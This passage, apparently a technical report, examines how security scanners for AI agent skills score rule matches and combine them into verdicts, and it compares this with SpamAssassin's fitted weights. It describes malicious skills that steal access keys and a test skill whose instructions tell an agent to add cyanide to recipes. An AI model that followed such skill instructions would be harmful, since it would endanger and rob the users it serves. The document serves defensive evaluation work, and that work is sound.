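# Hand-weighted scores in AI security scanners: what they mean, how they are combined and how to test them

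## What a weighted score can mean

Security scanners for AI agents check the material an agent loads (skills, tool servers, model files) for malicious or dangerous content. Many of them use hand-written rules, each worth a number of points set by the developers. The scanner adds up the points of the rules that match and turns the total into a verdict. The developers usually choose the points by judgement, without measuring how common attacks are or how often each rule matches harmless material. Spam filters and web application firewalls worked this way long before scanners for AI agents did.

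An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an AI agent how to do a task. People, including attackers, share skills on public registries. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign, uncovered in February 2026, that spread hundreds of malicious skills through the registry ClawHub.

NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* is an open-source scanner for such skills. Its published formula gives 50 points for a critical finding, 25 for a high one, 10 for a medium one and 5 for a low one, and multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill contains executable scripts. The verdict is "safe" up to 20 points, "caution" up to 50 and "do not install" above that. An invented skill, for example, sends spreadsheet summaries to a web service. Its script reads through the computer's environment variables, where programs often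 keep passwords and access keys (high, 25 points). The script also sends data to an outside address (medium, 10), and the list of packages it needs gives no version numbers (low, 5). These findings add up to 40 points, which the multiplier for scripts raises to 52, so the verdict is "do not install". If the author had listed the version numbers, the total would have been 45.5 and the verdict "caution".

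Each of the three tests is a *rule*, and each match is a *hit*. The 25, 10 and 5 points are *weights*, 52 is the *score*, and 51 is the *threshold* for the worst verdict. The labels high, medium and low describe *severity*, which is how bad the consequences would be if the finding were real.

*After the Party* (2026), a study of ClawHub, treats a match only as evidence that some content fits a fixed pattern, and leaves open whether the code would run, whether anyone could exploit it and what its author intended. The study also distinguishes "absent" from "unknown", which it uses for material that a rule could not evaluate. A sum of points loses this distinction because an unread file adds zero, just as a clean one does. Yang and colleagues found that SkillSpector missed one malicious skill because the skill's README file was over the scanner's size limit.

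They also ran SkillSpector's rules, without its optional language-model stage, on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The scanner flagged 461 of the malicious skills, a *recall* of 52.0%, and 102 of the harmless ones, a *false positive rate* of 17.3%. Its *precision*, the share of flagged skills that were malicious, was 81.9% (461 of 563). Precision depends on the *base rate*, the share of all skills that are malicious, which was 60% in this test set. An earlier survey confirmed only 157 malicious skills among 98,380 public ones, about 0.16%. At that base rate, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 0.5%.

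### Likelihood, harm and priority

Someone who reads "52 out of 100" may want to know how likely the skill is to be malicious, how much damage it could do, or whether to look at it before the others in the queue. One number can rarely convey all three. SkillSpector rates both a dependency with a known security hole and hidden instructions in invisible text as high, so each adds 25 points. Giving them equal points may be fair if the score measures possible damage, but it is hard to defend if the score measures evidence of malice, since plenty of honest authors use outdated packages and few have a reason to hide instructions.

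Yang and colleagues had to separate intent from harm before testing. They called a skill malicious if its author meant to compromise the user, suspicious if they could not determine the intent, and risky if the intent was legitimate but the behaviour could still do damage. Of 157 skills that an existing dataset labelled malicious, they confirmed 95. The same distinction helps explain a result in *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc and Paz, 2026). SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the skills classed as suspicious in the registry's final verdict, but only 6.8% of those classed as malicious. Koc and Paz describe the scanner's output as advice about risky agent behaviour rather than signals of known malware, so a low score on malware need not be an error.

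Priority depends on both likelihood and harm. A reviewer with little time would sensibly multiply the two, and might then open a skill with a 2% chance of stealing bank credentials before one with a 20% chance of showing unwanted advertising. On ClawHub, the order in which skills are reviewed probably matters more than the verdict, because SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the 84,560 skills there whose reports Yang and colleagues collected.

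Severity labels are a poor basis for such multiplication because they rank findings but don't measure how much worse one is than another. The number of medium findings that equal one high varies by scanner. In SkillSpector's formula it is two and a half. In AI-Infra-Guard, a Tencent scanner that subtracts penalties from 100, two mediums have the same effect as one high at the cut-off of 60 that Yang and colleagues chose. In Cisco's skill-scanner, one high finding blocks a skill, but no number of mediums does. NVIDIA itself treats high findings in two ways. A lone high finding scores 25, or 32.5 with scripts, which means "caution". But the triage policy in NVIDIA's *scanning agent skills* blocks release over any high finding until someone fixes or formally accepts it.

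### Ranking and calibration

A score *ranks* well if malicious items tend to get higher numbers than harmless ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A score is *calibrated* if its numbers can be read as probabilities, so that about 30% of the items given a score of 30% are malicious.

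A score can sort well without being calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes an extreme case, a model that always outputs just below 0.5 for negative examples and just above it for positive ones. It sorts them perfectly, but its probabilities are nearly as wrong as a perfect sorter's can be. A scanner that gave every skill the base rate as its score would be calibrated but useless for sorting.

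Medicine provides a less artificial example. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models that estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using data from two million people in the United Kingdom. Their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 and 0.776, but the model with the higher AUC overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other model, which was well calibrated, would have selected 110.

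Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) includes a proof that rescaling a score without changing the order of the items leaves the AUC unchanged. With enough labelled items, a developer can therefore measure how often items scoring 52 were malicious and report that probability instead, but this won't fix a score that ranks items badly. The correction also depends on how common malicious items are in the data used to make it. Van Calster and colleagues note that a model built where a disease is common can overestimate risk where it is rarer. A scanner calibrated on a test set that is 60% malicious would likewise overestimate risk on a public registry, where malicious items are rarer.

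### When adding points is right

Bayes' rule gives the conditions under which a sum of points has an exact meaning. It is simplest in odds, the probability of a thing divided by the probability of its opposite, so that a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. Before the scan, the base rate fixes the odds that an item is malicious. The hits then change them:

odds after the scan = odds before the scan × P(these hits | malicious) ÷ P(these hits | harmless)

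The ratio of the two probabilities is called the *likelihood ratio*. For a single rule that fired, it is the share of malicious items that trigger the rule divided by the share of harmless items that trigger it.

Now suppose the rules are *conditionally independent*. Among malicious items, knowing that one rule fired is no help in guessing whether another did, and the same holds among harmless items. (Across all items together the rules may well be correlated, since malicious items set off more of them. That does no damage here.) The probability of several hits is then the product of the separate probabilities, so the likelihood ratios multiply, and logarithms turn the product into a sum:

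log odds after = log odds before + log ratio of rule 1 + log ratio of rule 2 + …

Adding points is correct when each weight is proportional to the logarithm of the rule's likelihood ratio and the rules are conditionally independent. *Weight of Evidence*, Good's 1985 survey, calls the added terms "weights of evidence" and traces their use to Alan Turing's codebreaking in 1941. Turing measured them in decibans, where the number of decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 2 is about 3 decibans, and a ratio of 20 is about 13. The codebreakers called the total a "score". Good persuaded them to round their entries to the nearest half-deciban, which lost little accuracy, so whole-number weights are not a serious flaw in a scanner.

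As an example, rule A fires on 40% of malicious items and 2% of harmless ones, a ratio of 20, while rule B fires on 60% and 30%, a ratio of 2. A hit from A deserves more than four times as many points as a hit from B, although a developer thinking only of recall might give B the larger weight because it catches more attacks. If both fire, the combined ratio is 40. At a base rate of 1%, this raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 40 to 99, a probability of about 29%. Counting items gives the same answer. Among 100,000 items, 1,000 are malicious and 240 of those set off both rules, while 99,000 are harmless and 594 of those do. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same two hits give odds of 40 to 999, or about 4%.

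When a rule doesn't fire, that is also evidence, but SkillSpector's formula ignores it. Rule A doesn't fire on 60% of malicious items and 98% of harmless ones, a ratio of 0.61. For rule B, the ratio is 0.57.

| Hits | Combined ratio | Probability at base rate 1% | Probability at base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.35 | 0.35% | 0.03% |
| B only | 1.2 | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| A only | 11.4 | 10% | 1.1% |
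| Both | 40 | 29% | 4% |

A scanner that only adds points can still be exact. The developer divides each rule's hit ratio by its silence ratio (about 33 for A and 3.5 for B), takes the logarithm of the result, and moves the leftover constant into the threshold.

Real rules can be much weaker than A. Yang and colleagues report that in the scanner skillscan-security, one rule for undeclared network access fires on 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of benign ones, a ratio of 1.65, or about 2 decibans. SkillSpector's entire "do not install" verdict has a ratio of 3, based on the recall and false positive rate they measured for its rules alone.

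Hand-set weights were an issue in medical software decades ago. Doctors gave each rule in MYCIN, an early expert system for diagnosing infections, a "certainty factor" between −1 and 1. In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, a paper from the 1980s, Heckerman (2013) showed that the original definition made the answer depend on the order of the evidence. Starting from a probability of 0.4, a factor of 0.7 followed by one of −0.5 gives 0.41, and the reverse order gives 0.76. Heckerman then proved that only functions of the likelihood ratio have the properties MYCIN's designers wanted, such as giving the same answer in any order, and only under conditional independence.

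### When two rules match the same line

Independence fails most plainly when two rules detect the same thing. If a rule C fires on exactly the items where A fires, because both match the same line of code, C contributes no information. A scanner that adds C's points anyway gets a ratio of 20 × 20 × 2 = 800. At a base rate of 1%, that gives a probability of 89% when the true figure is still 29%. At 0.1%, it gives 44% when the true figure is 4%. Langley and Sage (2013) show this algebraically in *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers*, first published in 1994. A fully redundant feature's term is squared in the product, so the feature has twice the influence of the others.

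Rule lists for agent skills make it easy to count one problem more than once. SkillSpector has three critical rules that overlap: one for any call to exec(), which runs text as code, another for exec() combined with a source such as the network, and a third for outside input that flows into code execution. One line that downloads text and runs it could trigger all three and score 150 points on a scale that ends at 100, unless the program merges the hits. A milder case appears in ClawHub's *Skill Scorer* listing, where the scan report has two findings named "Vague Triggers", one high and one medium. One concerns the skill's description and the other its section on when to activate, but both arguably report the same problem of loose wording.

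Overlap can also be partial and confined to harmless items. Suppose every harmless item that sets off A also sets off B, but the two rules remain independent among malicious items. Both rules fire on 2% of harmless items instead of 0.6%, the joint ratio drops from 40 to 12, and at a base rate of 1%, the probability that an item setting off both rules is malicious is 11%. Something like this probably applies to the invented skill from the start of the section. A skill that steals keys reads them and sends them out, but so does any program that logs in to a web service. Yang and colleagues describe clawcall, a telephone-call skill that a scanner blocked for sending its access key back to the service that issued it.

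Dependence can also have the opposite effect, making two hits together stronger evidence than the sum of their weights. The scanner skillscan-security has separate rules for combinations, such as access to secrets along with network communication. Counting how often that combination occurs in each class would show whether it is strong evidence of malice or just routine.

Double counting usually shows up as overconfidence. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, found that naive Bayes, the standard statistical method that assumes conditional independence, pushes probabilities toward 0 and 1. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (2013) attributes the same fault in a system for diagnosing lymph-node disease to unmodelled dependencies. Ranking often suffers less. Langley and Sage remark that naive Bayes does surprisingly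 well in many domains with many correlated features. It did badly on chess endgames, mushrooms and congressional votes, and they improved it there by letting the program leave features out.

### What a hand-set weight leaves out

The 25 points for reading environment variables come from the label "high". Treating them as evidence of malice requires knowing how often the rule fires on malicious skills and how often on harmless ones. Labelled examples are the best source, and SpamAssassin's developers fitted the spam filter's weights to sorted mail. Without examples, experts can still give estimates if the question is precise. Heckerman criticised MYCIN's builders for asking experts vague questions, such as how strongly a finding confirms a diagnosis. He proposed asking them to imagine that the hypothesis starts at even odds and to give its probability after the finding. The correct answer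 is 95% for rule A and 67% for rule B, and the likelihood ratio follows directly. A developer could answer the same question for every rule in a scanner in an afternoon, although people's answers near 0 and 1 tend to be too cautious.

The base rate of attacks depends on where the scanner runs, so no rule's weight can include it. It is a constant in the sum of logarithms, so anyone who uses the same threshold everywhere, as SkillSpector does with 51, is assuming a particular base rate. If attacks become ten times rarer, the threshold has to rise by 10 decibans for a flagged item to be as likely to be an attack as before.

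Two or more rules can overlap by matching the same line, but separate weights for each rule can't record which rules overlap. SkillSpector's documentation lists 64 patterns, which make 2,016 pairs that could overlap, as well as larger groups.

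## Agent-skill scanners: from rule hits to a score out of 100

NVIDIA gives SkillSpector's formula in the README, the introductory page of the code repository. Each finding adds 50, 25, 10 or 5 points, with a multiplier of 1.3 for executable scripts. The scale stops at 100, and the "do not install" range has two bands, 51 to 80 (high) and 81 to 100 (critical). By July 2026 the README listed 68 patterns instead of 64, with the same points and bands. In that version, NVIDIA also documents the exit code, the number a program returns to the software that started it. SkillSpector returns 1 for a score above 50 and 0 for any lower score, so an automatic install check that reads only the exit code treats "caution" and "safe" alike.

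If a skill contains a script, two high findings give it a score of (25 + 25) × 1.3 = 65, which means "do not install", the most severe advice. One of the high rules matches any use of subprocess, Python's standard module for starting other programs. A skill that converts videos or saves work to a code repository has good reason to start another program, but two such calls are enough to reach that score.

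The scanner scores skills without scripts more leniently, so a single critical finding gives 50, which is still "caution". Yet one of the critical rules covers instructions that could cause physical harm, and a skill can contain those without a script. Under the triage policy in NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation*, a critical or high finding blocks release, so a team that follows the policy will block skills for which the scanner's exit code is 0.

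The README's sample report doesn't match the formula either. It scores a skill with a script at 78 and lists two high findings, one for collecting environment variables and one for sending data to an outside address. Two high findings total 50 points, or 65 after the multiplier. A score of 78 needs 60 points before the multiplier, so the report must have left out either one medium finding or two low ones. The README's table of rules also rates sending data to an outside address as medium, not high. With that rating, the two findings would score 45.5 and the advice would be "caution".

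NVIDIA gives no source for the multiplier of 1.3, although the README cites a survey in which skills with scripts were 2.12 times as likely to contain a vulnerability. If the presence of a script is itself evidence, the logarithmic sum in the previous section would add the same number of points to every skill that has one. A multiplier adds nothing to a skill with no findings and 15 points to a skill with 50 points. Multiplying makes sense if a finding in a script is stronger evidence than a finding in the text, but the documented formula multiplies both.

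### The formula in the code

The cloud company GreenNode published a tutorial that traces a SkillSpector score through the source code of version 2.8.1. The scoring function uses the README's four point values but applies them differently. It multiplies each finding's points by a confidence between 0 and 1. It counts a rule's first hit in full, the second at half and the third at a quarter, and ignores the rest. The multiplier of 1.3 applies only to findings in executable files.

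GreenNode's example is chef-assistant, a test skill that comes with SkillSpector. Among its cooking instructions is a line that tells the agent to add cyanide to every recipe, and its script sends passwords and access keys to an outside server. SkillSpector's rules produce six findings:

| Finding | Points | Repeat factor | Confidence | Script factor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction (critical) | 50 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 47.5 |
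| Collecting environment variables (high) | 25 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.3 | 22.75 |
| Sending data outside (medium), first hit | 10 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Same rule, second hit | 10 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Same rule, third hit | 10 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.3 | 1.95 |
| No declared permissions (medium) | 10 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 7 |

The total is 93.5, which the program rounds down to 93. The README's formula would give 115 × 1.3, or about 150, capped at 100.

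All three hits for sending data come from one line of code. The rule has nine text patterns, and the line matches three of them because it posts to a web address, attaches data in a common format and uses an address that starts with "api". The shrinking repeat factors limit this double counting, but the second and third hits still add about 7 points for the same behaviour.

The repeat factors also apply per rule, not per line. Two separate subprocess calls now score at most 48, "caution", and three score at most 56. But a single line that starts a program with shell=True could score 65, because it could match both the subprocess rule and the rule for "tool parameter abuse", which has shell=True as one of its examples. Both rules are high, and both count in full because they are different rules. The order of the hits also matters a little. Chef-assistant would have scored 94 if the program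 had taken the most confident of the three hits on the data-sending line first.

The code and the README lead to different recommendations for the invented skill in the previous section. The skill's two script findings are worth at most 32.5 and 13 points. The missing version numbers are in a package list, which is not an executable file, so they add 5 points instead of 6.5. The program reduces the total of 50.5 to 50, so the recommendation is "caution" instead of "do not install", even at full confidence. Without its script, chef-assistant would score 47 for the cyanide line alone, which also results in "caution", with an exit code of 0.

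The developers wrote the confidences into the code, one for each text pattern, with an extra 0.1 if the match is in a Python, JavaScript or shell file. Because these confidences aren't measured frequencies, multiplying points by them only resembles calculating priority from likelihood and harm. To check them, a developer would have to count how often each pattern's matches turn out to be real.

The number of analysers also affects the score. With its language-model stage on, SkillSpector found 18 issues in chef-assistant instead of 6, and the score rose to 100. That stage can remove findings as well as add them. A new rule, however, can only raise a sum of this kind or leave it unchanged, so a fixed threshold of 50 becomes stricter as the rule list grows. A failed analyser can lower the score. When GreenNode scanned a harmless skill without the language model's login details, three analysers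 failed. The report still showed "0/100" and "safe", and listed the failures in a separate block further down.

Published tests disagree about how strongly a score above 50 indicates that a skill is malicious. In Yang and colleagues' figures for the rules alone, the "do not install" verdict had a likelihood ratio of 3. *SkillScreen* (2026) includes results for version 2.12.0 of the scanner on two other test sets. On one, it flagged 10.5% of malicious skills and 0.7% of benign ones, a ratio of 15. On the other, it flagged 1.3% of malicious skills and 1.8% of benign ones, so a flagged skill was slightly less likely to be malicious than an unflagged one. Koc and Paz report that skills on ClawHub with a clean verdict scored 22.1 on average, and suspicious ones 59.3. The tests used different skills and scanner versions, so they can't show how much of the variation comes from the formula.

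### Starting from the strongest finding

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector with three layers. The static layer applies 58,674 rules from public collections and passes on each hit with its severity and location, without adding up the hits. In the dynamic layer, a language model (Claude Opus 4.8) tries out the skill for up to five minutes in a sandbox, an environment isolated from real systems. The model runs harmless steps such as setup checks, skips dangerous ones and notes what it skipped and why. Other software records commands, network traffic and file changes. In the last layer, a group of language-model agents uses the evidence to produce a verdict and a final score.

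Only the dynamic layer has a scoring formula. Its rules look for patterns such as downloading a file and then running it. A pattern starts at 40, 70 or 100 points for low, medium or high severity, and a multiplier then adjusts for the quality of the evidence. The multiplier is 0.45 for a security-related remark with no source in the skill, 0.70 for an instruction that is in the skill's files but did not run, 1 for behaviour observed in the sandbox, and 1.15 if several records confirm it. The weakest kinds of evidence cannot score more than 25 or 30 points. A dangerous command from the skill's files that the sandbox blocked scores at least 85, so its original severity makes no difference.

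The program then combines the patterns:

score = min(100, strongest + 0.1 × sum of the others + bonus)

The bonus is 0, 5, 10 or 15 points, depending on how many independent groups of evidence support the finding. Before counting, the program removes duplicates that go back to the same statement. The bonus doesn't apply if the sandbox has already recorded malicious behaviour. A score of 35 or more counts as malicious.

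Truong-Le and colleagues built the formula around the strongest pattern so that weaker findings would not dilute a severe one. Weaker findings can still add up, because the base scores are close together. One low-severity instruction in the skill's files scores 40 × 0.70 = 28 points, which is below the threshold. Four different ones score 28 + 0.1 × (3 × 28) = 36.4, which is above it, unless one of the formula's limits on weak patterns applies. In SkillSpector, four low-severity findings in a skill without scripts score 20, which is rated "safe".

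### The same findings under different formulas

A fair comparison has to separate the points for each finding from the way a formula combines them. Every column but the last in the table below uses SkillSpector's points, which are 50 for critical, 25 for high, 10 for medium and 5 for low, and assumes a skill without scripts and all confidences at 1. The last column uses Truong-Le and colleagues' points for instructions that did not run, which are 70 for high, 49 for medium and 28 for low. Their scale has no critical level, so the table counts critical findings as high. It also leaves out their bonus.

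| Findings | Sum | Strongest + 10% of the rest | Maximum | Noisy-OR | Weighted average | Truong-Le's formula and points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 critical | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| 2 high | 50 | 27.5 | 25 | 43.8 | 25 | 77 |
| 10 low | 50 | 9.5 | 5 | 40.1 | 5 | 53.2 |
| 1 high, 3 medium | 55 | 28 | 25 | 45.3 | 18.6 | 84.7 |
| 1 critical, 10 low | 100 | 55 | 50 | 70.1 | 43.9 | 98 |

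Each column would need its own threshold, so the order of the rows matters more than the numbers. Under SkillSpector's documented sum, one critical finding scores the same as two high ones or ten low ones. That is correct only if each finding is separate evidence and the points are in the right proportion. If the ten low findings are ten packages without version numbers in one list, they are closer to one fact than to ten. If they all came from one rule, the code in version 2.8.1 would count at most three of them, for 8.75 points.

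Taking the maximum means assuming that findings overlap completely, so only the strongest one counts. Cisco's skill-scanner has a rule of this kind, and medium findings never add up to a block. Such a rule can miss malicious skills. In an example from Truong-Le and colleagues, the scanner marked the malicious skill emotion-bird as safe despite several medium findings.

Taking 10% of the rest assumes that the other findings are mostly repetition, whatever they are. The bonus and the removal of duplicates make this less crude, because they depend on whether the evidence in a particular skill comes from separate sources. Aguara, another scanner, gives extra points to a finding with others within five lines of it. Nearby findings may be parts of one attack, such as reading a key and then sending it, but they may also be several matches for the same code.

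*Noisy-OR* treats each number as the probability that a finding is a real problem and calculates the probability that at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Noisy-OR combines two findings at 25% into 1 − 0.75 × 0.75, or about 44%. This is right for independent faults, such as two possible security holes in different files, but wrong for two clues about one author's intentions. At a base rate of 1%, a clue that raises the probability of malice to 25% has a likelihood ratio of 33. Two independent clues of that strength raise it to about 92%, far above 44%. If both clues come from the same line, the probability is still 25%, and noisy-OR is too high.

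The weighted average comes from Palo Alto Networks' *Risk Severity Calculations*, the documentation for a product that rates the AI agents in a company. The product scores a single agent by adding 100 points for each critical risk, 50 for each high one, 25 for each medium one and 10 for each low one. For a group of agents, it averages their scores with weights of 64 for critical agents, 16 for high, 4 for medium and 1 for low. The table above applies these weights to the findings in one skill, which the company did not design them for. Adding ten low findings to a critical one lowers the score from 50 to 43.9, so an attacker could make a skill look safer by adding small faults. Rig Security, which developed its own scoring formula, considered an average with decreasing weights and noted that it dilutes extreme values.

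Dilution also affects groups of agents, but an arithmetic error hides it in Palo Alto Networks' documentation. One example has two critical agents with an average score of 180 and 300 low-risk agents with a score of 10. The documentation gives the weighted total as 60,600 and the result as 141.6, which is "high". The correct total is 2 × 180 × 64 + 300 × 10 = 26,040. Dividing this by the total weight of 428 gives 60.8, which is "medium". The next example adds five high-risk agents and contains the same error. Its result should be 67.0 instead of 135.0.

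None of these formulas is right for every pair of rules. Rules A and B from the previous section were worth 13 and 3 decibans. The sum, 16, is correct if they are independent, and the maximum, 13, is correct if B only repeats A. If every harmless item that sets off A also sets off B, the two hits together have a ratio of 12, or about 11 decibans, less than A's 13 alone. A second hit can therefore weaken the evidence. Of the formulas in the table, only the average can fall when findings are added, and it falls for a different reason. To know how to combine two rules, someone has to count how often they fire together on malicious and on harmless items.

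The points for each severity are as much a matter of judgement as the formula. SkillSpector counts a critical finding as equal to ten low ones, as does Palo Alto Networks' product when it scores a single agent. XBOW's *Risk score* describes a score for web applications that uses 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, from critical down to low, so a critical finding equals four low ones. XBOW calls its score a relative signal for triage, not a calibrated measure of business risk.

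### The test on 140 skills

Truong-Le and colleagues collected 400 malicious and 300 benign skills. MalSkillBench, a public benchmark, supplied 200 of the malicious skills and 100 of the benign ones. The other malicious skills came from the security company Datadog, and the other benign ones came from a public list of recommended skills, which the team did not check for malicious content. They used 560 skills to develop their detector and choose thresholds, and kept the other 80 malicious and 60 benign skills for the final test.

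They also tested existing scanners on the same 140 skills. OSS-Detect-Backdoor is a Microsoft tool for finding backdoors in software packages, and YARA matches files against public collections of malware signatures. For these two and for Cisco's scanner without a language model, they counted alerts and flagged a skill if the count reached a threshold. They used the Cisco scanner's own verdict when it ran with a language model.

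| Detector | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Recall | False positives (of 60) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor, 6 or more alerts | 26 | 0.33 | 17 | 1.1 |
| YARA, 11 or more alerts | 73 | 0.91 | 49 | 1.1 |
| Cisco, 1 or more alerts | 73 | 0.91 | 33 | 1.7 |
| Cisco with a small language model | 68 | 0.85 | 40 | 1.3 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' full pipeline | 68 | 0.85 | 5 | 10 |

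An alert count is a score in which every hit has the same weight, and here it did little to separate malicious skills from benign ones. YARA produced an average of 106 alerts on benign skills and 60 on malicious ones, and OSS-Detect-Backdoor produced 11.7 and 6.3. On the development skills, the AUC was 0.47 for YARA and 0.49 for OSS-Detect-Backdoor, which is no better than guessing. It was 0.72 for Cisco. Benign skills probably triggered more alerts because long, capable skills give the rules more to match. *SkillsMetric* (2026) reports a similar result for a different scoring system, applied to the instruction files of 138,133 public skills. The highest-scoring skills were mostly legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners, which need commands that look dangerous.

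The two Cisco results are hard to compare. Recall fell from 0.91 to 0.85 when the language model was switched on, even though, as Yang and colleagues describe the scanner, the model can add findings or raise their severity but cannot remove what the rules found. The drop is probably due to a change in the decision rule. In the first configuration, one alert of any severity was enough to flag a skill, while the scanner's own verdict depends on high and critical findings. The 40 false positives may also be largely due to the model used, Qwen3 8B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card. Yang and colleagues found that the same scanner with the newer Qwen3.6 missed 4.9% of malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of benign ones, although on different test data.

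The full pipeline had the same recall as Cisco's scanner with its language model and one-eighth as many false positives. It also used much larger models, including Qwen3.5 122B for planning and the final decision, and Truong-Le and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their design. The test included only 60 benign skills, so the actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 18%. All the Datadog skills are malicious and all those from the recommended list are benign, so a detector could gain accuracy by recognising the style of a collection. A likelihood ratio of 10 is still modest for a public registry. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, as in the survey cited earlier, only about one flagged skill in 60 would be malicious.

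To find out which evidence mattered, the team gave the same language-model agents different parts of it and compared their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect detector. With the skill's content alone, F1 was 0.70, and the agents missed 26 of the 80 malicious skills and raised 21 false positives. Adding the sandbox evidence raised F1 to 0.85, with 17 missed and 5 false positives. Adding the static hits as well raised it to 0.89, with 12 missed and again 5 false positives. With the content and static hits but no sandbox evidence, F1 fell to 0.50, as the agents raised only 3 false positives but missed 52 malicious skills.

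The sandbox evidence was clearly the most useful addition, but some of it may not come from running the code. Claude Opus 4.8 read each skill in the sandbox and its refusals were recorded, so the agents received a stronger model's opinion along with the logs. The full pipeline is also slow. Its last layer took an average of 156 seconds per skill, not counting the sandbox run. Running that layer on one skill at a time would take about five months for the roughly 85,000 skills that Yang and colleagues collected from ClawHub, which helps explain why registries still use rules and points.

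The experiment didn't test the scoring formula. Truong-Le and colleagues call the dynamic score a heuristic summary, not a calibrated probability, and they didn't measure how the results change with other coefficients or limits. For example, they didn't try replacing 0.1 with 0, which would have turned the formula into a maximum, or with 1, which would have turned it into a sum, apart from the bonus in both cases.

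The formula doesn't always determine the verdict. Research-lookup, one of the five false positives, had a dynamic score of 27.5, which two findings capped at 25 points each would produce without a bonus. The threshold was 35, but the agents still called the skill malware and gave it a final score of 92. They cited an installation command that downloads and runs a script, and an access key that the skill sends to the key's own service. Their report also includes a finding, with a confidence of 100, that the same kind of installation command is a harmless setup instruction.

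## SpamAssassin: fitting the weights of hand-written rules to sorted mail

SpamAssassin is a free spam filter from the Apache Software Foundation. People write its rules, for example one for mail that begins "Dear Friend". Most rules add points to a message's score when they fire, but a few look for signs of legitimate mail and subtract points. By default, a message with 5 points or more counts as spam. SkillSpector works in much the same way, except that NVIDIA sets the points by judgement. SpamAssassin's developers set most of theirs with a program that searches for the values that best separate spam from legitimate mail in a large hand-sorted collection.

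Volunteers supply the collection by sorting their own mail, running the rules over it and uploading a log of the rules that fired on each message. SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check*, the procedure for version 3.1.0, reports about one million messages from about 15 volunteers. Version 3.3.0 had about seven volunteers. Developers sometimes check the logs for obvious mistakes but mostly trust the volunteers' sorting. The developers vote on the new scores before a release.

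Totals for each rule would not be enough because, as SpamAssassin's developers explain, the right score for one rule depends on all the others. If two rules always fire together, like A and C in the first section, a program that fits the points to whole messages can only determine their combined value, so it divides the 13 decibans between them.

This effect can be large in SpamAssassin's published score file. Each rule has up to four scores, because users can switch off the network tests, which look up senders and links in outside lists of known spammers, and a statistical filter that learns from the words in a user's mail. The rule HK_NAME_DRUGS is worth 4.299 points with both off and 0.001 with only the network tests on, presumably because those tests already catch the same messages.

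Until version 3.0.0, SpamAssassin used a genetic algorithm to find the points. The program starts with 50 random sets of scores and keeps replacing some of them with mixtures and slightly altered copies of others, favouring sets with a low cost. In Apache's code, the cost of a set is, by default:

cost = points by which spam falls short of 5 + 10 × points by which legitimate mail exceeds 5

The code also adjusts the factor of 10 to account for the numbers of spam and legitimate messages. If the numbers are equal, a spam message with 3 points gets a penalty of 2, and a legitimate message with 7 points gets a penalty of 20. A message on the right side of the threshold gets no penalty. The search was slow. A test of ten runs on about 42,000 messages took four days (Mason, 2004, *10-Fold Cross Validation*).

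### What a point means

In *A Plan for Spam*, Paul Graham (2002) complained that when a filter gives a message a score of this kind, "no one knows what it means", not even the filter's developer, and asked how many points a message should get for containing the word "sex". He preferred to calculate probabilities from word counts in about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages. In that mail, a message containing "sex" had a 97% probability of being spam and one containing "sexy" 99%, and Bayes' rule gave 99.97% for a message containing both.

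The objection was fair at the time. The genetic algorithm found scores that led to few errors, but its cost function gave no meaning to an extra point. Henry Stern, then a doctoral student at Dalhousie University, wrote a replacement in which an extra point did have a meaning. *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool* (Stern, 2004) describes this replacement, a perceptron, which is the simplest kind of neural network. It needed about 15 seconds of processor time instead of several hours.

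For each message, the perceptron first adds up the weights of the rules that fired, plus a constant called the bias:

f = bias + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here x is 1 if the rule fired and 0 if it did not. The logistic function then turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))

The target is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. The error signal is the gap between the target and y, multiplied by a factor that is largest when y is 0.5:

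E = y × (1 − y) × (target − y)

Finally, the program multiplies E by a learning rate (2 by default), divides the product by one more than the number of rules that fired, and adds the result to the bias and to the weight of each rule that fired. It goes through the collection 15 times, in a new random order each time.

Suppose the bias is −4 and a spam message sets off two rules with weights of 1.0 and 1.8. The sum is −1.2, so y is 0.23, which is too low for spam. E is 0.137, and the program adds 0.137 × 2 ÷ 3, or 0.09, to both weights and to the bias. If the same message came up again immediately, y would be 0.28. The factor y × (1 − y) keeps these changes small when y is near 0 or 1, even if the answer is wrong, which limits the damage from messages that a volunteer put in the wrong pile.

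After training, Stern converts the weights to points:

score = −threshold × weight ÷ bias

With a bias of −4 and a threshold of 5, a weight of 1.6 becomes 2 points and a weight of 2.4 becomes 3 points. The meaning of a point follows from this conversion. If S is a message's total score, the weights of its rules must add up to −bias × S ÷ 5. Putting this into the first formula gives:

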